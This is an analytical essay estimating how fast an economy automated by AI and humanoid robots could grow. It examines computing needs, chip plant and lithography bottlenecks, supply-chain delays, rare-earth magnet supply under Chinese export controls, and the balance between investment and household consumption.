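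The feedback becomes strong once there are enough robots to expand all these industries together. If output reached 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, about 7 million would be in service, doing the work of some 20 million people, less than 1% of the world's labour force. As robots took over more of the work, growth in their numbers would depend less on how fast people could expand robot factories and more on how fast the whole industrial economy could copy itself, which the von Neumann growth rate measures.

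## Chip production and the supply of computing power

Robots and the AI systems that take over desk jobs all need computing power. The first waves of robots would need little. By Binder's central estimate, the roughly seven million humanoids that could be in service at the end of 2030 would use about 7% of the AI computing power that chipmakers will have sold by the end of 2026. Replacing every worker in the world would take about eight times the total sold by then, and advanced chip plants take years to build.

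### Computing for the world's workforce

If one petaflop (10^15 calculations a second) is enough to match a human brain, as Binder assumes, each of his eight-chip, 30-petaflop servers can replace about 130 workers. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so replacing them all would take 27 million servers. At $425,000 each, including buildings and cooling, they would cost about $11 trillion, or roughly a tenth of a year's world output. At 12 kilowatts each, they would draw about 320 gigawatts (GW).

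The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing power. The first and last rows use the ends of the range Carlsmith considers plausible.

| Calculations a second to match a brain | Servers | Cost | Power | Share of world electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 270,000 | $0.11 trillion | 3 GW | 0.1% |
| 10^15 (Binder's assumption) | 27 million | $11 trillion | 320 GW | 9% |
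| 10^16 | 270 million | $110 trillion | 3,200 GW | 89% |
| 10^17 | 2.7 billion | $1,100 trillion | 32,000 GW | 890% |

If replacing each worker took ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the servers would cost about as much as the world produces in a year and use most of the world's electricity. Companies could still automate the best-paid jobs, but they could not replace everyone until they had built far more power plants.

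Carlsmith's range is wide because he multiplies three uncertain numbers. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which its cells signal to each other. Each synapse carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Nobody knows how much calculation it takes to reproduce a synapse's response to one signal, and Carlsmith allows for 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 operations a second, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17.

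Even if we knew exactly how much computing the brain does, we would not know how much an AI worker needs. Binder treats Carlsmith's central figure for the brain as a loose upper bound, since AI built for a single task can already do some jobs with less computing than a brain. But a general AI system might use more than a brain, at least at first.

### AI computing installed so far

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's supply of AI computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

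Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Around 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). At that rate, the total sold will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

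An H100 does about 2 petaflops, so replacing all 3.5 billion workers would take about 400 million H100-equivalents. Binder estimates 27 million servers, which contain only 215 million chips, because he assumes each chip is nearly twice as fast. He prices H100 servers but seems to use a speed rating that applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. At the ordinary rating, H100 servers for the whole workforce would cost about $21 trillion and draw 600 GW.

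Today's power use supports the higher figure. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 GW for the chips alone. A whole data centre draws about twice as much as its chips, so 400 million H100-equivalents would need more than 530 GW. Newer chips do more calculations per watt and per dollar, which brings the estimates closer to Binder's.

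If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips wore out, the total sold would pass 400 million early in 2029 and reach 4 billion, enough for the ten-times case, in the second half of 2031. AI investment may already be on course to pay for the smaller total. In an interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said he expects AI investment to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade (Patel 2026). But Epoch AI warns that such growth is not guaranteed after 2026, when AI investment will already be close to $1 trillion a year.

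Robots would also have to compete with other users for these chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. Better chip design narrows this gap somewhat. According to Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

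### From investment to finished chips

A new chip plant takes roughly three to six years to reach full output. The times below come from an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States. Some stages overlap because companies order machines while they are still building the plant.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Building the plant | 2–4 years |
| Waiting for a lithography machine after ordering it | 12–18 months |
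| Assembling that machine and setting it up in the plant | 7–9 months |
| Processing one wafer | up to several months |
| Raising the yield of a new process | 1–2 years |

An advanced chip plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion, and most of that pays for its hundreds or thousands of machines. The machines stand in a clean room, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and other machines etch the patterns, add layers and clean the surface. A wafer goes through thousands of steps before it is cut into chips.

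Many of the first chips a new plant makes don't work. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by finding the cause of each defect, changing the process and running more wafers. Raising the yield from 35% to 70% doubles the plant's useful output without any new machines. But a change in step 50 may not cause a defect until step 350, so engineers can wait months to learn whether a fix has worked.

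### Lithography, memory and packaging

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The Samsung engineer says it makes about 65 a year, at around $300 million each. (He also says 65 a quarter, but that many would cost more than all the machines ASML sells.) ASML sold 113 new lithography machines of all types in the third quarter of 2026, according to Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

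ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). If both increases applied equally to EUV machines, output would rise from 65 to about 110 a year. The company now says the planned expansion won't meet demand in either year and is looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Customers are already trying to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

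The supply of AI computing has grown much faster than the supply of lithography machines, partly because each new generation of chips is more powerful and partly because AI has taken production capacity from other products. AI chips now bring in around a third of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, calculates. If AI took all of TSMC's capacity, its share could triple, but only once. After that, growth would depend on new plants and better chips. Suppose plant capacity grew 30% a year and chips improved by another 30%, the rate at which Epoch AI says computing per dollar has risen. Computing output would then grow by

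1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times a year,

and double every 16 months. That is nearly as fast as Binder's economy, but much slower than the present doubling every nine months.

AI chips also depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, so 400 million H100s would need 32 billion gigabytes, roughly a year's worldwide production of working memory for all kinds of computers. Manufacturers must then join the memory and processor in a single package. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), a blog post, describes this packaging as a primary limit on AI hardware, closely tied to the supply of memory. The boards beneath the chips are also scarce enough that buyers are signing multi-year contracts.

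Chip sales are growing faster than chip production. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the chip market is growing only 11% in constant dollars, and higher prices account for most of the remaining sales growth. The shortage is only one cause of those higher prices.

### The case that AI would barely speed up chip plants

The Samsung engineer argues that even human-level AI would increase chip production only slightly in the next two to three years. He imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, and then adds capable humanoid robots. He starts from an industry forecast that advanced chip capacity will grow 14% a year, and expects AI and robots to raise that rate by 20 to 30%, to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

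He expects AI to speed up the office work considerably. It could trace defects, plan construction, design production lines and train technicians. But he thinks several physical steps would take about as long as they do now:

- ASML's suppliers have to grind optics and make other specialised parts, and ASML then has to assemble, test and calibrate each machine.
- Engineers have to run real wafers to find defects, because no simulation captures how thousands of steps interact. Some defects appear only when a plant is producing in volume.
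- Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength.
- New equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop with time.

Robots add little to his estimate because machines already do almost everything in an advanced chip plant except maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so owners would test it for months before trusting it. People can also learn the simpler technician jobs in eight to ten weeks.

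The engineer knows chip plants well, but he calls his estimate of 20 to 30% a guess. The estimate also depends largely on its three-year horizon, because a plant begun today would produce little in that time, however many AI systems and robots were available. It therefore can't show how fast the industry could grow afterward. Each plant takes years to build, but companies could build many at once.

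He also focuses more on what robots could do inside a chip plant than on what they could do for its suppliers. Extra workers and machine tools might help lens and parts makers expand, even if each lens still took as long to make. ASML plans to expand by 30% a year without human-level AI, which suggests that strong demand can speed up this part of the supply chain. But its new machines add to a large number already in use, so chip capacity would at first grow by less than 30% a year.

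### Whether a small industry could hold back the rest

A commenter told Binder that chips might limit an industrial explosion, and thought the shortage might come at the economy's fourth doubling instead of its first. Binder answered that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. That answer was about how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries.

His answer works for an economy that already has enough chip plants under construction. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing mix, so the economy could supply even several times as much capital for chips. His answer works less well for the years before enough plants are under construction. If companies started building new plants only when useful robots appeared, the plants would add almost nothing for at least three years. An economy doubling every year would by then be eight times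 as large, and would have had to get its computing from plants that companies had started earlier.

Another commenter pointed out that EUV machines may be much harder to produce in greater numbers than the equipment for older kinds of chip. Older chips could do some of the same work as newer ones. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes without EUV, counts as 0.32 of an H100 in Epoch AI's data. The two chips are about the same size, so replacing H100s with A100s would take about three times as much silicon and about 1.8 times as much electricity. An economy short of EUV machines could therefore still expand its computing, at a higher cost, but it would also need more memory and packaging.

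Binder could test part of the disagreement by separating advanced chips from other electronics in his tables and giving them their own lead times, which he said would be easy. ASML's output would be more direct evidence. The engineer says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML increase production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, nearly twice what its present plans imply. He would also reconsider if AI could predict a plant's yield accurately without running wafers.

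Measuring how much computing AI systems use to do whole jobs would help even more, because that is the most uncertain number in the calculation. At the present growth rate of chip sales, each tenfold error in that number shifts the estimated date when there is enough computing for the world's workforce by about two and a half years.

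## Lead times, transport and dependence on few suppliers

One of Binder's conditions for yearly doubling is that new factories, mines and power plants take only months to build. Chip plants don't meet this condition, since they take three to six years to reach full output. Most factories are built faster than chip plants, but few are ready within months. How much these delays slow growth depends on how much capital has to wait and whether builders know about the delays early enough to plan around them.

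### Lead time and throughput

Lead time is the delay between committing resources to something and having it in use. A supply chain can have a long lead time and still deliver a great deal. Suppose a shipping line lands 10,000 tonnes of copper a week after a five-week voyage. Its throughput is 520,000 tonnes a year, and the amount at sea at any moment is

10,000 tonnes a week × 5 weeks = 50,000 tonnes.

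Doubling the number of ships would double copper deliveries, but each tonne would still spend five weeks at sea. A factory with constant needs can offset this delay by ordering five weeks ahead. A factory whose needs double every year has to order for the size it will be when the ship arrives, and copper that could have earned a high return on land sits unused during the voyage.

### What a delay costs at different growth rates

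In an economy growing at rate g, capital that waits L years in an unfinished factory costs e^(gL) times as much as capital that starts work at once, just as it does in an unfinished mine, because it misses L years of growth. For a two-year wait at 3% growth, the factor is 1.06. At growth of 0.8 a year, it is

e^(0.8 × 2) = e^1.6 ≈ 5.

A simple one-sector economy shows what this does to growth. Suppose each unit of working capital produces 0.8 units of new capital a year, and new capital takes L years to start work. The capital that starts work today left the factory L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The growth rate is therefore 0.8 / e^(gL), or

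g × e^(gL) = 0.8.

| Delay before capital starts work | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 |

A two-year delay halves growth rather than cutting it to a fifth, because a delay raises costs less when growth is slower. At a growth rate of 0.38, waiting two years multiplies costs by only about 2.1.

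### Binder's results for buildings and equipment

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder includes these delays in his calculation for American industry. He uses one delay for structures, such as factory buildings and power lines, and another for equipment. Without delays, the economy in his calculation grows at a rate of 0.79 per year.

| Equipment delay | No structure delay | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
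|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A one-year delay to structures lowers growth to 0.60, compared with 0.49 in the one-sector economy. The main reason is that structures are only about 49% of the capital by value, and the rest starts work immediately. With that split, the simple equation becomes

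g × (0.51 + 0.49 × e^g) = 0.79,

which gives 0.57, close to Binder's figure. If structures and equipment both wait six months, his model gives 0.58 and the simple equation 0.59. The detailed model is therefore no better at absorbing delays. It slows less only when part of the capital arrives on time.

### How long factories take to build

Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which he says took 168 days, or about six months. Denain and Rivière give eight months, which agrees with Binder's figure if he is counting working days. Most factories take one to two years to build. Standard machinery arrives within weeks of an order, but some specialised machines take more than a year.

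On average, capital sits idle for less than the full construction time, because builders commit it gradually. In a one-year project, they pour the foundations at the start and install the last machines just before opening, so the average is about six months. Binder uses six months for structures and one month for equipment in his main results. He thinks robot crews working around the clock, with AI managing deliveries, could finish a factory in three to six months.

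His conclusion doesn't require factories to be built within months, provided that equipment arrives promptly and the finished factory works. If equipment takes five weeks to arrive and install, his table implies a doubling time of 12 months when factories take six months to build, 13 months when they take a year, 14 when they take two years and 17 when they take four.

Many factories don't work well at first. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941 and completed its first bomber there in the autumn of 1942, but it did not reach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. If a new plant's output rises steadily from zero to full over a year, its capacity sits idle for another six months on average. This delay affects the machines as well as the building. Adding it to Binder's main assumptions would lengthen the doubling time from about 13 months to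 nearly 16.

### How delays add up along a chain of suppliers

A factory's equipment depends on a long series of earlier deliveries. The magnets in a robot's motors, for example, start as ore. Mining companies extract and concentrate the ore, refiners separate it into pure oxides and turn those into metal, and other firms make the alloy and then the magnet. Including an intermediate chemical treatment, the process has seven stages.

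Suppose each stage takes two weeks of processing and is followed by three weeks in which the material travels, sits in a warehouse, passes inspection or waits for a free machine. The whole journey takes

7 × (2 + 3) = 35 weeks,

of which only 14 are processing. Machines that worked twice as fast would save just seven weeks. At growth of 0.8 a year, money spent on the ore costs 1.7 times as much by the end of the 35 weeks. Most of the spending comes later, though. If it is spread evenly over the journey, the average wait is about half as long and the factor is 1.3. At 3% growth it is 1.01, so companies today have little reason to hurry.

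Binder applies delays to finished equipment and structures, and his tables leave out stocks of materials, so his growth rates are somewhat too high for an economy with supply chains this slow.

A single missing part can also hold up the assembly of a whole machine. If a robot needs 100 separate deliveries and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time, there is only a 37% chance that they all will. Companies hold spare stock to guard against this, which ties up more capital.

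A delay costs far less when the builder expects it. Suppose a factory needs one machine that makes up 1% of its cost and takes a year longer to arrive than everything else. If the builder knows this in advance, they can order the machine a year early, which ties up 1% of the capital for that year. If they find out only when the rest of the factory is finished, the other 99% sits idle for a year. At growth of 0.8, that idle year is equivalent to paying 2.2 times as much for the factory.

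### The car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

Carmakers suffered a delay of this kind after the pandemic began. In the spring of 2020, they expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics, which people were buying to work from home. Car sales recovered within months, but chips take months to make and the chip plants were full. In 2021, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned, often because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars. By 2022, the average wait for chips of all kinds had risen from about three months to about six.

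Longer waits also made buyers order chips faster than they used them. A company that uses 100 chips a week needs 1,300 on order at all times if delivery takes 13 weeks, and 2,600 if it takes 26. If the wait rises from 13 to 26 weeks and the company places the extra orders over 13 weeks, it orders 200 chips a week while still using 100. The supplier sees demand double, and the extra orders lengthen the queue. Once the wait falls back to 13 weeks, the company has 1,300 chips too many on order and orders nothing for the next 13 weeks.

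Some buyers also place the same order with several suppliers, then cancel the extras. This is how chipmakers went from shortage to surplus. By 2024, sales of car chips were falling as customers used up their stocks. Makers of gas turbines have good reason to wonder how many of their orders buyers will cancel.

Fast growth would make such mistakes larger. A company that expects its needs to double every year, and buys equipment with a two-year lead time, has to order for four times its present needs. If its needs double every 18 months instead, they will grow to only 2.5 times their present level, and it will have ordered about 60% too much. With a lead time of three months, the same error would leave it with only 6% too much.

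### Rare-earth magnets in robots

The car-chip shortage ended when demand settled and suppliers caught up. A shortage can last longer when nearly all the supply comes from one country whose government decides who may buy. Rare-earth magnets are the clearest example among the parts robots need.

Rare earths are a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Neodymium and praseodymium, mixed with iron and boron, make some of the strongest permanent magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep these magnets strong when hot. Strong magnets let a small motor produce a lot of turning force. According to S&P Global, a humanoid robot may need 30 or more motors.

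Alden estimates in *The robot boom has a magnet problem* that one humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets, including 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. The dysprosium figure depends on how hot the motors run, which robot makers don't disclose. An average electric car needs only 1.4 kilograms of magnets, but they have to withstand more heat, so a car uses 1.2 times as much of the metals that make magnets heat-resistant as a robot does.

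The world's rare earth supply could support the early growth of robot production. By Alden's figures, ten million humanoids a year would use about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024, and 12% of the dysprosium and terbium. A hundred million a year, the average needed to reach Musk's billion robots in ten years, would take more than the entire supply of both pairs. A study covered in Rocking Robots' *Robot production increases demand for rare earth materials* compared 18 materials at production levels of one million and ten million robots or drones a year. It found no unmanageable pressure on most of them, and rated neodymium-praseodymium the riskiest.

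### China's share and the export licences

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of the permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005, China made about half of the magnets. A newer IEA estimate, reported by Enlit World, puts China's refining share at 85% in 2025, after refiners expanded in the United States and Malaysia.

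In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports to the United States fell to 46 tonnes in May. Carmakers in several countries cut production, and some closed plants temporarily. Exports recovered once officials granted licences, but magnets made outside China still cost considerably more.

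China announced much wider export controls in October 2025, adding five more rare earths and requiring licences even for goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. A month later, after a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, it suspended the new controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that export controls remain in dispute.

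The suspension has never covered the licence requirements of April 2025. Exporters still have to apply case by case for those seven elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2026, China's commerce ministry said it was ready to keep facilitating the review of export licences for Europe, as Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports.

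*China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, even though sales to the United States and Japan faced restrictions. The United States received 512 tonnes in August, 13% less than a year earlier. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) cites analysts who think China is deliberately approving licences more slowly. China tightened its rules for Japan in January. Magnet exports to Japan were 52% lower in July than a year earlier and 17% lower in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Lead times for buyers in both countries therefore depend on Chinese officials' decisions as well as on how quickly factories can supply magnets.

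Magnets are essential but cheap, so a shortage of them barely shows up in an input-output table. The IEA calculates that rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value and that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the car's cost. Yet full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

### Building magnet plants elsewhere

MP Materials, an American mining company, began building a magnet plant in Fort Worth, Texas, in April 2022. More than three and a half years later, in December 2025, it was about to start commercial production, according to S&P Global. In February 2026 it chose a site for a second, much larger plant costing $1.25 billion, which it expects to begin commissioning in 2028, Manufacturing Dive reports. The company is aiming for a capacity of about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At Alden's range of magnet weights,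 that would be enough for two to five million humanoids a year if all the magnets went into them.

Other countries will still depend on China for years. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, including their planned expansions, to meet about a quarter of those countries' refining needs and less than a fifth of their magnet needs in 2035. New projects would meet some of the remaining needs, but not all of them.

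A new magnet factory needs specialised machinery, which can take several years to arrive. Engineers then have to adjust the process until the magnets pass customers' tests. Magnet makers can halve the dysprosium they need by placing it only at the edges of the crystals in the magnet, but just one company outside China supplies equipment for this, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost.

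Financing is another obstacle. Customers want proof that a plant works before they sign long contracts, but lenders want contracts before they pay for the plant. MP Materials got around this with a ten-year agreement under which the US defence department supports demand for its magnets. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over a decade, less than 1% of the value of the yearly production at risk. The obstacles are therefore mostly a lack of coordination and experience, which robots alone would not supply.

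### Shorter chains, stockpiles and redesign

Companies can shorten a supply chain by putting its stages next to each other. MP Materials is building its second magnet plant less than ten miles from the first. In the seven-stage example, neighbouring plants that coordinated their work might cut the time between stages from three weeks to half a week, and the total from 35 weeks to 17.5. China already has such clusters of suppliers, with shared infrastructure and skilled workers, which is one reason its magnets are cheap. But a cluster concentrates risk, since a flood or a change in the law can stop every stage at once.

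Stockpiles can keep buyers supplied during an interruption, such as a dispute over licences, and for magnets they are cheap. The IEA puts the net cost of holding a year's worth of exposed imports, for all countries outside China, at about $200 million a year. As with copper reserves, fast growth in use depletes stockpiles sooner. If use doubles every year, a stock equal to one year of present use lasts nine months. Covering the three years and eight months that MP Materials needed for its first plant would take a stock equal to 17 years of present use, so stockpiles can't replace new plants for long.

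Manufacturers can reduce their need for scarce magnets by redesigning their products. Alden describes motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but make a motor about 30% heavier for the same turning force. These motors would probably suit most robot joints, though not the small ones in hands. Car makers can also use motors without permanent magnets, which would leave more magnets for robots. Higher gearing allows smaller magnets, but it could move the shortage to gearboxes, the scarcest parts in Denain and Rivière's count. Alden, however, thinks precision gearboxes don't limit Western robot makers.

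Manufacturers have made such changes before. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan worked with its industry to use less, and its demand fell 30% below the 2010 level. SMM's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* forecasts that output of industrial robots will grow 15% in 2026 and their use of magnets 9%, which implies about 5% less magnet per robot. Such savings help when an industry grows slowly, but if output doubled every year, growth would offset even a 30% saving in about six months.

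### What better planning by AI could change

AI could help most with unexpected delays. A planning system that knew every part's lead time could order the slowest parts first, so that one late machine did not leave a whole factory idle. If suppliers could see what customers actually used, they could also ignore duplicate orders and avoid building for demand that didn't exist. These gains depend on companies sharing information with suppliers and competitors, which they often refuse to do.

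Planning helps less when a political decision causes the delay. An AI system could warn that a government might withhold licences and recommend a stockpile or a different motor, but it couldn't predict exactly when this would happen. It also couldn't eliminate the time needed to ship materials by sea or test a new magnet, though it might reduce the number of failed trials.

Export controls would slow some countries more than others. A robot maker in China can buy magnets without an export licence, and the factories that supply most of its other parts are often nearby. Alden expects tighter controls to concentrate robot production there. World output could then keep growing fast, while output elsewhere grew only as fast as other countries could build their own mines, refineries and magnet plants.

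## When households would gain: investment, consumption and goods that stay scarce

Binder's last condition for yearly doubling is that owners reinvest most of what their factories make. Steel and electricity that go into new factories aren't available to households, so heavy reinvestment reduces what people get now in order to make them richer later. Even eager investors would need several years to change what the economy produces, because it now makes mostly consumer goods and services.

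### Too few machine makers

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the fastest-growing mix of industries would require machinery to rise from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. That can't happen in a year, because the few plants that make machines must first make the equipment for more such plants.

In the second part of the series, Binder begins with a rough estimate of how long the change would take. Suppose investors put a share s of the present economy's output each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector grows at a rate g without outside help and needs c dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Its output matches that of the whole present economy after

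T = ln(1 + gc/s) / g years.

The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on buildings and equipment. With s = 0.13, g = 0.6 and c = 3, the formula gives 4.5 years. If investors put in a thousandth of GDP instead, the time rises to only 12.5 years, because the sector soon supplies nearly all its own capital. Binder's figures are about five years and about twelve.

### The turnpike theorem

Binder's fuller model covers 71 American industries, each limited by its installed capacity. Consumption and net exports stay at today's level. An imaginary planner decides which industries to expand, and it makes little difference whether the planner's final goal is more electricity or more shoes.

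The reason is the turnpike theorem, named after an American word for a toll motorway. Drivers take local roads to a nearby town but head for the motorway first on a long trip (Panek, 2022). In economics, the motorway is the mix of industries that grows at the von Neumann rate. Efficient growth paths stay close to that mix most of the time if they are long enough (Keeler, 1970, *A Twisted Turnpike*). A planner who wants a huge number of shoes in ten years should therefore build steelworks and machine-tool plants first, and shoe factories near the end.

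Suppose machines can make either consumer goods or more machines, and their number grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year when they make only machines. A new machine takes two years to produce as much as went into building it, so building one is worthwhile only if more than two years remain. A planner who cared only about total consumption over ten years would make only machines for eight years, then only consumer goods for two. People would end up with about eleven times as many goods as if the economy had made only consumer goods all along, but they could not survive the first eight years without any. Binder therefore keeps consumption from falling.

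He measures the economy's size by its power output, since all production needs energy. Power is also the slowest to expand of the industries that matter most for growth, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Machinery and metals double within months. The table shows how many years power output takes to reach each multiple of today's level if new plants start work immediately.

| Power output | Free labour, current equipment use | With the cost of robots and computing | With that cost, running day and night |
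|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes 2.4 to 4.3 years, but the third takes only 1.1 to 1.5 years because the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix by then.

### Adding delays and consumption

Plants take time to build, and people would want to consume some of the extra output. Binder therefore combines construction delays with limits on how much of its output the economy invests. Binder's results assume that equipment runs day and night.

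| Share of output invested | Construction delay | Years to twice today's power | Years to four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | Over 10 |

With half of output invested and a half-year construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Increasing the delay from zero to one year adds about three years to the first doubling, whereas cutting investment from 50% to 30% of output adds about one. Investing more than about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

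An investment share of 30% is not far above the present world average of about 25%. A share of 50% would be much harder to reach, though China has come close.

Households would notice little at first. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces. If half of output went into investment, total output would have to rise by 60% before consumption could rise above today's level (0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6). That would take roughly three years if total output grew in step with power. A government also couldn't order more of everything at once, because several industries already send their whole surplus to consumers and would have to add capacity first. But in Binder's results, within a few years people in an economy that invests 60 to 80% of its output consume more than people in one that invests little.

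### About nine years to a tenfold rise

A tenfold rise is 3.32 doublings. In the case with half of output invested and a half-year delay, two doublings take 6.6 years. Binder calculates in his later article that an economy reinvesting half its output eventually doubles every 20 months, or 1.67 years. The rise would therefore take

6.6 + 1.32 × 1.67 ≈ 8.8 years.

If the later doublings each took 2.3 years, as the second did, the total would be 9.6 years. A fair reading is about nine years after full automation, and Binder writes "within a decade or so".

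The tenfold target assumes that everyone lives like a wealthy American. Bringing everyone up to the American average would take about 3.3 times today's electricity output, since the world generates about 3,900 kilowatt-hours per person each year and the United States about 13,000. On the same path, the world would reach that output in about six years.

These dates are for what the economy could produce. If it were still investing half its output after a tenfold rise, households would consume only about six times as much as they do now. For consumption to rise tenfold, either output would have to rise sixteenfold, which would take another year or so, or investment would have to fall back to a fifth of output.

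Applying an American model to the whole world could bias the estimate either way. The United States imports much of its machinery, so the world as a whole starts with a larger share of machine makers, and China with an even larger one. This larger share would shorten the first doubling. But many poor countries have weak grids and few industrial suppliers, and would need far more than a tenfold rise to catch up.

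Nine years also looks early because the estimate assumes a half-year delay, which is much shorter than today's waits for turbines, transformers or mines. A one-year delay would push the tenfold rise back to about twelve years. The transition model also ignores that oil would run out by about the second doubling. If the switch to solar power with batteries then cut growth to a little over half its rate, as Binder's earlier figures imply, the tenfold rise would take between ten and a half and twelve years.

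On the other hand, the model includes no new technology beyond the automation itself. It also starts from today's economy, although a world close to full automation would probably have already begun building more machine factories. Binder mentions this, and adds that investors might hesitate at first and robot builders would need time to learn.

### Why prices could rise first

Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the first years of the build-out. A machine tool that could equip an automated factory would be worth far more than today, so investors would outbid other buyers for it. They would also outbid homebuilders for construction workers. High prices would bring idle factories back into use, and factories might employ more people than before while the boom lasted. On a small scale, data centres have already taken gas turbines that other buyers wanted.

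Borrowing would probably become expensive too. In von Neumann's model, the rate of interest equals the rate of growth, because nobody lends at 5% when a new factory returns 50%. A family seeking a mortgage would compete with factory builders for the same money. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* fears that energy and material prices would rise just as robots pushed wages down, and asks who would rescue people who had lost well-paid jobs and could not refinance their debts.

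Falling wages would hold some prices down. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* describes a widely read essay warning that companies could replace office workers with AI and consumer spending could fall. In that scenario, output rises while income from work almost disappears, which the essay calls "ghost GDP". Clothes and restaurant meals might then get cheaper while copper and machine tools became more expensive, but people without wages would gain little from the lower prices.

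The prediction that prices would rise early is an inference from how the build-out would work, and Binder's transition model can't test it because it has no market prices. The model holds consumption at today's level, so households always get enough steel and power, however much investors want. In a real market, households that were outbid would consume less than they do now, unless a government taxed the new factories and gave households the money.

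### Reusing what already exists

The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Binder tested whether converting them could relieve the shortage by letting the planner demolish any of them and recover part of their value as materials or usable space. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, power output doubled at most a few months sooner.

One reason is that people are still using most of these assets. The other is that a large part of the surplus is housing, and a house contains little that a steelworks could use. Delaying purchases of cars and appliances would also free very little, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

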